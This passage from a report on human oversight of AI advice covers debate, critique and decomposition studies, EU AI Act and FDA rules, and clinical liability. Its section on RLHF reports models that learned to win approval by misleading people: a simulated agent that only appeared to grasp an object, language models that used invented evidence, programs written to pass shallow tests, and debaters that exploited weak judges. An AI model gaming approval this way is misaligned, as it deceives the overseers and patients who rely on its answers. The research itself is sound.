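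The ten people in that group also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the best, though ten people are too few to be sure. The researchers then trained a newer model on the two best performers' research records, but this did not make it more accurate.

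### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. A judge who can't find the flaw in a wrong answer may still understand it when the opposing debater points it out. For debate to work, the judge must find true claims more persuasive than false ones, and the debaters must be able to tell the judge something useful.

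Early results depended on the second condition. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about stories. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped more than *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. Their debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues confirmed the advantage of debate with LLMs as debaters. They also found that judges became less accurate as the single adviser became stronger, because the judges agreed with it more often.

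Newer experiments have tested people who already hold an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views on COVID-19. Participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but went from 61% to 60% with a single GPT-4o adviser. When the adviser argued against a participant's correct answer, the participant abandoned it about half the time.

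This comparison is kind to debate, because the adviser was assigned the wrong side about half the time. An ordinary chatbot gives the answer it considers best. Rahman's figures allow a rough estimate of how well people would do with such a chatbot. They ended up right in 84% of sessions when the adviser was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If an adviser is right with probability c, their accuracy would be

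0.84c + 0.37(1−c)

which equals the 70% they achieved with debate when c is about 0.7. An adviser that was right more often than that would help people more than the debate did, provided that they responded to it in the same way. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such protocol gave human judges an advantage over a modern model that simply argues for its own answer.

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people as judges of questions on little-known scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each question. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

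The improvement is weaker evidence than it appears. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too few to distinguish a final accuracy of 57.6% from guessing between two answers. The other groups started at 50% to 52%, so the debate group may have started low partly by chance and then regressed to the mean. The evidence is stronger when combined with results from a second group, whose members also read a debate before discussing it. Together, the two groups reached 61% accuracy.

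Judges who were more confident after the debate were more accurate, but even among the most confident 28%, a quarter were wrong. Weighting several people's votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65%. Letting them discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

Hearing both sides therefore seems to help people, mainly by giving them modest protection against a wrong adviser. But in a clinic, two debating LLMs could both lack the fact that decides the case, and the health worker would have no reason to choose either.

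### Pointing out flaws and showing evidence

In *critique*, a model points out possible flaws in an answer. For this to work, the model must find real flaws, and the person must be able to tell them from invented ones. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained for critique in 2024, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did not outperform the model alone. In Recchia's second study, the list of things to look up was a mild form of critique, and most of its suggestions did not point to real flaws.

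Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI's analysis help people check facts. Crowd workers judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to realistic questions were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, a majority vote of workers was right more often than it was (71% against 61%).

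The researchers tried nine kinds of assistance on the uncertain sentences. Only search results with selected quotations improved accuracy overall. This evidence raised workers' accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made workers significantly less accurate when it was wrong. A debate between two AI analyses had no clear effect in either case.

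Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to several workers with the evidence display. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, reducing errors from 236 to about 168. However, about 125 of the remaining errors were in sentences that no person had checked because the AI was confident. ASHABot in Rajasthan has the same weakness.

The benefit of the evidence display also faded as the workers gained practice. Their accuracy without help rose from 75% to 83% on the full set, and evidence no longer improved their judgement of the uncertain sentences. Showing them the AI's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, now made their judgement worse than it was without help. A clinic should therefore test an aid again after its staff have used it for a while.

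### Splitting a hard question into parts

*Decomposition* breaks a question into smaller ones that a person can answer. It works if she can judge each part and the answers together settle the original question. Even then, small errors add up. If a conclusion depends on ten parts and she has an independent 95% chance of judging each correctly, she has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right.

Some of Bowman's participants asked the chatbot about each option as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia and colleagues recommended the same technique to their participants, who still did worse than the model. Recchia's team also tried software that split answers into single facts and checked each one by web search, but it did no better than asking a model directly.

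*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging test, on a task closer to real work. A user who wants a website often can't describe everything it needs. The software has her choose between or rank options for one part of the site at a time, instead of leaving her to explain it in an ordinary chat. She can also answer that she doesn't know or doesn't care. A model then writes the full list of requirements.

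Across 37 test cases, the list included 67% of the intended requirements with GPT-5, compared with 50% in ordinary chat. The share rose from 36% to 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 57% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, another LLM played the user in these tests. Only one real non-expert used the system, on ten cases, so it is not known whether the gains would hold for others.

The website user is also the authority on what she wants, whereas a health worker's preferences don't determine whether a treatment is safe. Zhou and colleagues say that their system isn't intended for safety-critical fields. In medicine, decomposition would suit questions such as "Is the patient pregnant?" or "Is her blood pressure still high on a second reading?", because the health worker can answer them better than the AI can. It would not show her whether the AI had left out an important question.

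### Training a model to win approval

An overseer's mistakes can also shape the model. Developers often train LLMs through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate answers and the model is then rewarded for answers that people would probably approve. If people approve some wrong answers, the model may learn to produce more answers that look right to them.

Researchers saw something similar in 2017, when they trained simulated agents by asking people which of two video clips looked closer to the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that exploited people's difficulty in judging depth on a screen by only appearing to grasp an object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues. Cues that would help people judge a plausible medical explanation are harder to find.

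Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect with language models. They trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write computer programs, using rewards from software that imitated human approval. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The 35 people judging the story answers were experienced readers and the ten judging the programs were students who knew Python, so they lacked time rather than knowledge.

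Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. For programs, the share rose by 18 points. Some trained models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Others wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run. In the earlier model of oversight, a_w, the chance of accepting wrong advice, went up while the AI's error rate e stayed about the same.

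ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* casts doubt on how often this happens in normal training. It reports that Wen's software cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The software that assigned the reward was not given the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When the critics restored the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating.

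The critics repeated only one version of the story task and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. So Wen's result still shows that a model can become better at persuading people without becoming more accurate, but it does not show how large the effect is in ordinary training.

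If a health worker can't check an answer against anything, her approval resembles the reward in the flawed set-up, which came from software that hadn't read the story. Training a clinical model on her approval alone could make it more persuasive but no safer. Developers could reduce that risk by also using test results, or the judgement of a doctor who had examined the patient.

Debate might help here too, but the evidence so far comes from studies with AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training with debate reduced this kind of gaming, compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In another, the debaters learned to exploit the weaker model judging them.

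### Work without an answer key

Most of these experiments use reading comprehension or quiz questions because researchers can score them. They make ordinary readers "non-experts" by limiting their time or hiding the story from them. This kind of ignorance is unusual because the readers could understand the deciding sentence as soon as someone showed it to them. A health worker, by contrast, may see a correct sentence about a drug and still not know whether it applies to her patient.

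In a quiz question, one of the answers is also guaranteed to be right. A treatment plan has no such guarantee, and even experts may disagree about the answer, as the doctors in the Kano trial did. Bowman and colleagues told participants the right answer after every question, which real overseers seldom learn. This feedback probably did not inflate the scores much, since participants improved by less than one point on average between the first and second halves of the work, but it did let them find out which ways of questioning the model worked.

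Debate also takes too long for a clinic to use with every patient. Each task in Rahman's study took about 11 minutes, as long as the median patient visit in the Kenyan trial. A clinic might still use debate for a few difficult or dangerous decisions.

In one respect, the experiments may understate how well health workers can oversee AI. Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which people had almost no knowledge of their own, to study models that have more knowledge than their overseers about everything. Health workers have information the AI lacks, such as local conditions and how the patient looks. It could be sensible for a health worker to trust her own knowledge where she has it and follow the AI elsewhere, though this won't help people supervise a model that has all the knowledge they do.

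That strategy may lose value as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues tested four kinds of oversight in game-like settings, and that all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger. Debate did best.

### What AI laboratories use, and comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such oversight protocols in production. Whether that is true depends on which methods count. Jain and colleagues include training on AI feedback guided by written principles, and developers often train models on AI feedback. Bodkin and colleagues also describe Anthropic's automatic reviews of AI-written code, which are close to critique. The claim is more convincing if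 it refers only to debate, critique or decomposition used to help a human judge. The studies described here, including the one from Google DeepMind, are all experiments, though a laboratory could use such a method without publishing this.

In the same paper, Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The experts responsible for that code may approve more of it than they can read.

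They propose *comprehension audits*. An independent auditor picks a piece of research or code, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. They must thoroughly understand its design, what it does and how they made it, but they don't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field understands. If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and any release that depends on it, until they have fixed the problem. A team that fails repeatedly would have its authority to release anything suspended.

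This audit relies on a sample, as the rechecking of tuberculosis slides does, but it tests people's understanding instead of the output. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety scheme for leading AI developers that makes such understanding a condition for continuing work. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Fear of exposure led nurse-midwives in Rajasthan to skip questions, but it should matter less here because the people audited can't simply decline.

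A clinic could do something similar at little cost. Once a month, a supervisor could pick a few patients and ask the health worker, with the software closed, why she had accepted or rejected the AI's advice about them. This would show whether she understood her decisions, but the supervisor would still need to plant errors in the advice to find out whether she notices a new mistake.

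## What laws and product rules require of the person overseeing

A clinic that audited its health workers' understanding in this way would do so by choice. Rules in the European Union (EU) and the United States assume that a competent person will check a medical AI system's output. But both largely let the system's maker decide who that person is, and neither sets a test for them.

### The EU's duties for makers and clinics

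The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops and sells an AI system the *provider*, and the organisation that uses it, such as a clinic, the *deployer*. The Act's oversight duties cover *high-risk* systems. A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also lists high-risk uses in other areas, including employment, education and law enforcement.

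*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate".

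Article 14 sets no qualifications for the overseer. *Article 26* requires a clinic to use the system according to the provider's instructions, choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. Neither article requires the overseer to be a doctor. If the provider writes "for physicians" in the instructions, that becomes the intended standard, and the provider can lower it by writing "for trained community health workers" instead.

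Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They object that only the provider has to make overseers aware of it, although the provider can't control some of its causes, such as an overseer's motivation and the way her workplace is organised. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that someone relied on a system too much, a regulator would need to know the right answer, and for many decisions nobody does. The doctors in Kano, for example, couldn't agree on one. Awareness may not prevent the bias either, since flawed advice misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

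The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 does not require this two-person check for medical advice.

### Postponement and a possible exemption for medical devices

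None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. They were postponed mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 did not change.

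Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A private clinic could keep using a device first sold in early 2028 without either duty, as long as the provider didn't significantly change the design. Developers often replace LLMs, so many exemptions will depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

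The amendments also relaxed a general duty on AI literacy, which already applies and covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. In practice, a clinic would document its training without certifying anyone's competence, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The stricter wording of Article 26 will still apply to high-risk systems.

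The European Commission may also reduce the postponed duties for medical devices. By August 2027 it must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it can limit some of the Act's requirements there, including Article 14 but not Article 26.

A separate proposal from December 2025 goes much further and would free AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026). It would move the device laws to a part of the Act's product list where neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants lawmakers to delete this provision because it would remove safeguards such as human oversight and training for deployers. After EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on the other amendments in May 2026,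 Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) described the revision of device law as still to come.

### The US test: can a professional review the basis?

The EU requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can check them. In the US, software that a professional can check may not be regulated as a medical device.

A 2016 law sets four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement. It must also be intended to let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets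 these conditions in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, last revised on 29 January 2026.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that the software or its label name the intended user, list the information the software needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and tested it. The output should show which facts about the patient mattered and which were missing. FDA gives an example of software that is not a device: a program that ranks cancer drugs using clinical studies, provides the full reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. In another example, a program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way but is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the best matches.

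In both examples, FDA expects the professional to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. A community health worker may have neither, so the full reports would satisfy the fourth condition but be of no use to her. The condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A company therefore doesn't have to show that users catch errors, although FDA says some developers may need to test their software with users. An explanation can also give people something to review and still mislead them, as the LLM explanations of skin images misled lay people.

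Software for urgent decisions fails FDA's fourth condition because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations, and FDA notes that automation bias increases under such pressure. Software that detects a life-threatening condition and raises an alarm is therefore a device. Penda's red alerts about an infant's low blood oxygen would probably have made its tool a device in the US. But FDA considers how urgent the decision is, not how many patients are waiting. A clinical officer with 11 minutes per patient may have as little time to read a study about a non-urgent drug as about an urgent one.

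The exemption also depends on the user's credentials. FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state, territory or other governing body to provide health care. This includes practical nurses and technologists as well as physicians. Software that gives such recommendations to patients or their carers is a device, though FDA does not enforce device rules for some of it.

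### WHO's recommendations for large models

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments on regulating AI but can't regulate it itself. In January 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, which process images or sound as well as text. The WHO warns that health workers may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, or leave difficult choices to a model. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve such models for health care, and require independent audits after release when an organisation uses them on a large scale.

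WHO wants auditors to publish results for different types of user, such as by age, race or disability. Also reporting results by users' training would show whether a model that is safe when doctors use it is also safe when community health workers use it.

### A physicians' tool in a clinic without a physician

Suppose a company sells an LLM tool that recommends treatments and labels it "for use by physicians". A rural clinic with no physician gives it to a community health worker. The tool recommends the wrong drug, she accepts the advice, and the patient is harmed.

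If the clinic is in the EU and the high-risk duties apply to the tool, the clinic is in the weakest position. It ignored the provider's instructions, and because the provider had specified a physician, it would struggle to show that its health worker had the necessary competence. These duties fall on the clinic, not its employee, but a self-employed health worker who bought the tool herself would be the deployer and would have to meet them. National law determines whether an employee is also liable for negligence.

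The label doesn't fully protect the company either. Oversight under Article 14 must also aim to reduce the risks of *reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A company that sells to rural clinics it knows to be short of doctors could hardly argue that this misuse was unforeseeable. The Act doesn't specify what the company should have done. The company might have made the software ask for the user's qualification, or block certain drugs until a doctor confirms them.

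None of this applies if the clinic is in Kano. The Act covers deployers that are in the EU or whose system's output is used there, and providers that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. Even a European company that sold the tool only in Nigeria would apparently fall outside it.

In the US, the label helps the company because the exemption depends partly on naming physicians as the intended users. FDA's guidance covers which software counts as a device and gives the clinic no duties. The clinic's decision to give the tool to someone other than a physician would be left to the courts and to state rules on who may practise medicine.

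Suppose the company starts advertising the tool to community health workers. If the state certifies them to provide health care, they may count as professionals, and the tool may remain exempt if they can understand the basis for its recommendations. If the state doesn't certify them, the tool becomes a device. The tool could therefore be exempt for one worker and a device for another with the same training and ability to spot a wrong drug, because they work in different states.

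WHO's recommendations would help mainly either before the clinic bought the tool, if a national agency refused to approve it for unsupervised use by health workers, or after an audit revealed the problem. They would not determine who should compensate this patient.

### What task-shifting programmes define

Compared with a good task-shifting programme, both sets of rules are vague. STRETCH, the South African trial of nurse prescribing, shows the difference.

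| | STRETCH | EU AI Act | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | HIV treatment for patients who meet set criteria | Whatever the provider's instructions cover | Non-urgent decisions, from medical information |
| Training | At least four sessions, with written guidelines | "Necessary" | A licence, registration or certificate, and "sufficient" training |
| Supervisor | Nurse managers, with doctors as backup | "Necessary support" | None specified |
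| When to refer | Any change of drugs, or a patient outside the criteria | None specified | None specified |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a law for all high-risk AI can't list the patients a nurse may treat. But someone has to fill in the details, and clinics may not do it well. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that firms asked to document competent oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. The lay counsellors in Goa, by contrast, had to pass an exam and a supervised internship.

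It is just as unclear whether overseers must be retested, although some staff in India and Kenya lost their resuscitation skills within seven months. An EU clinic that trained an overseer once and never tested her again would arguably break Article 26 once she had lost the necessary competence, but without a test nobody would know. Task-shifting programmes can also neglect such checks, as the unsupervised malaria testing in Zambia shows.

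Providers could settle much of this themselves, because clinics must follow the instructions for use. A provider could require overseers to pass a test with planted errors, repeat it every six months, and refer patients with certain symptoms. Providers have little commercial reason to do so, because strict instructions deter clinics and a "physicians only" label costs nothing. The technical standards that the EU is waiting for could set a minimum for everyone. Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, which would at least let the requirements change as the evidence does.

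Under Article 26, a clinic with reason to think that a system poses a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The clinic must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A supervisor could recheck a random sample of these logs, as tuberculosis laboratories do with slides, but the Act requires this only if the provider's instructions call for it. The logs may also leave out the health worker's final plan, which a reviewer would need.

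### Should the law insist on a qualified person?

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, that the human oversight required for AI is often symbolic. Clinicians approve AI output after a cursory look because they are short of time, prone to automation bias and constrained by their institutions. A single reviewer may also miss harms to particular groups of patients. They also argue that requiring oversight makes the clinician responsible and hides the role of the organisations that designed and bought the system.

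The viewpoint offers an argument rather than data, but some of the field evidence supports it. In Kano, health workers followed bad suggestions almost as often as good ones. The Kenyan roll-out is a partial counterexample because officers came to act on more of the red alerts. However, that doesn't show that they got better at rejecting bad advice.

The other criticism is that the check may be impossible. Organisations often use AI in rural areas because no expert is available. In Nigeria, for example, an app called Ubenwa has helped detect birth asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in newborns, where there were no specialists. A rule that only a medical expert may oversee such a tool would keep it out of the places that need it most. Some legal scholars therefore want to move the duty from the clinician to the state, which would test and certify the tool before anyone used it and provide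 remedies for harm. They base this on the human right to benefit from science, and argue that the right to health includes access to care as well as its quality.

How much a strict rule costs depends on how many patients it actually brings to a doctor. Take the invented example from the model of oversight, in which the health worker makes 408 errors per 1,000 cases alone and 285 with the AI's advice. Suppose a doctor using the same AI would make 100. If the rule gets a doctor for a share f of patients and leaves the others to the health worker without AI, the number of errors per 1,000 is

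100f + 408(1−f)

This is below 285 only if f is above about 40%. Where no doctor is within reach, f is close to zero and the rule causes up to 123 extra errors per 1,000.

But that result assumes the AI helps the health worker a lot. In Kano, the central estimate was that the AI's feedback reduced treatment errors by 0.9 percentage points, and it may not have reduced them at all. If the AI prevented only nine errors per 1,000, the rule would be worthwhile if it brought a doctor to at least 3% of patients. The access argument therefore gets stronger as the tools improve, but it is weak for a tool that nobody has shown to help its users.

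State certification also has limits as a replacement. A regulator can test the AI's answers before launch, but it can't see that a blood pressure reading was wrong or that the pharmacy has run out of a drug. If the regulator tests the tool with physicians, it learns little about how health workers will use it. Certification would have to cover both the tool and its intended users, and be repeated after a major update.

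Both criticisms would take some of the burden off the individual overseer, although they differ on who should carry it. Abulibdeh and colleagues also consider it unrealistic, and possibly dangerous, for poorer countries to rely on a clinician always being available to check the AI. They want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and want liability to shift from clinicians to the institutions that design and use AI.

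The EU's wording allows a compromise because it requires the necessary competence, not a medical degree. A provider could write instructions for community health workers that limit the tool to a few common conditions, set a test, list the symptoms that require referral, and have a doctor elsewhere recheck a sample of cases. That doctor could cover many clinics, much as one controller rechecks tuberculosis slides from many laboratories. The clinic would still need funding for the doctor's time and somewhere to refer patients.
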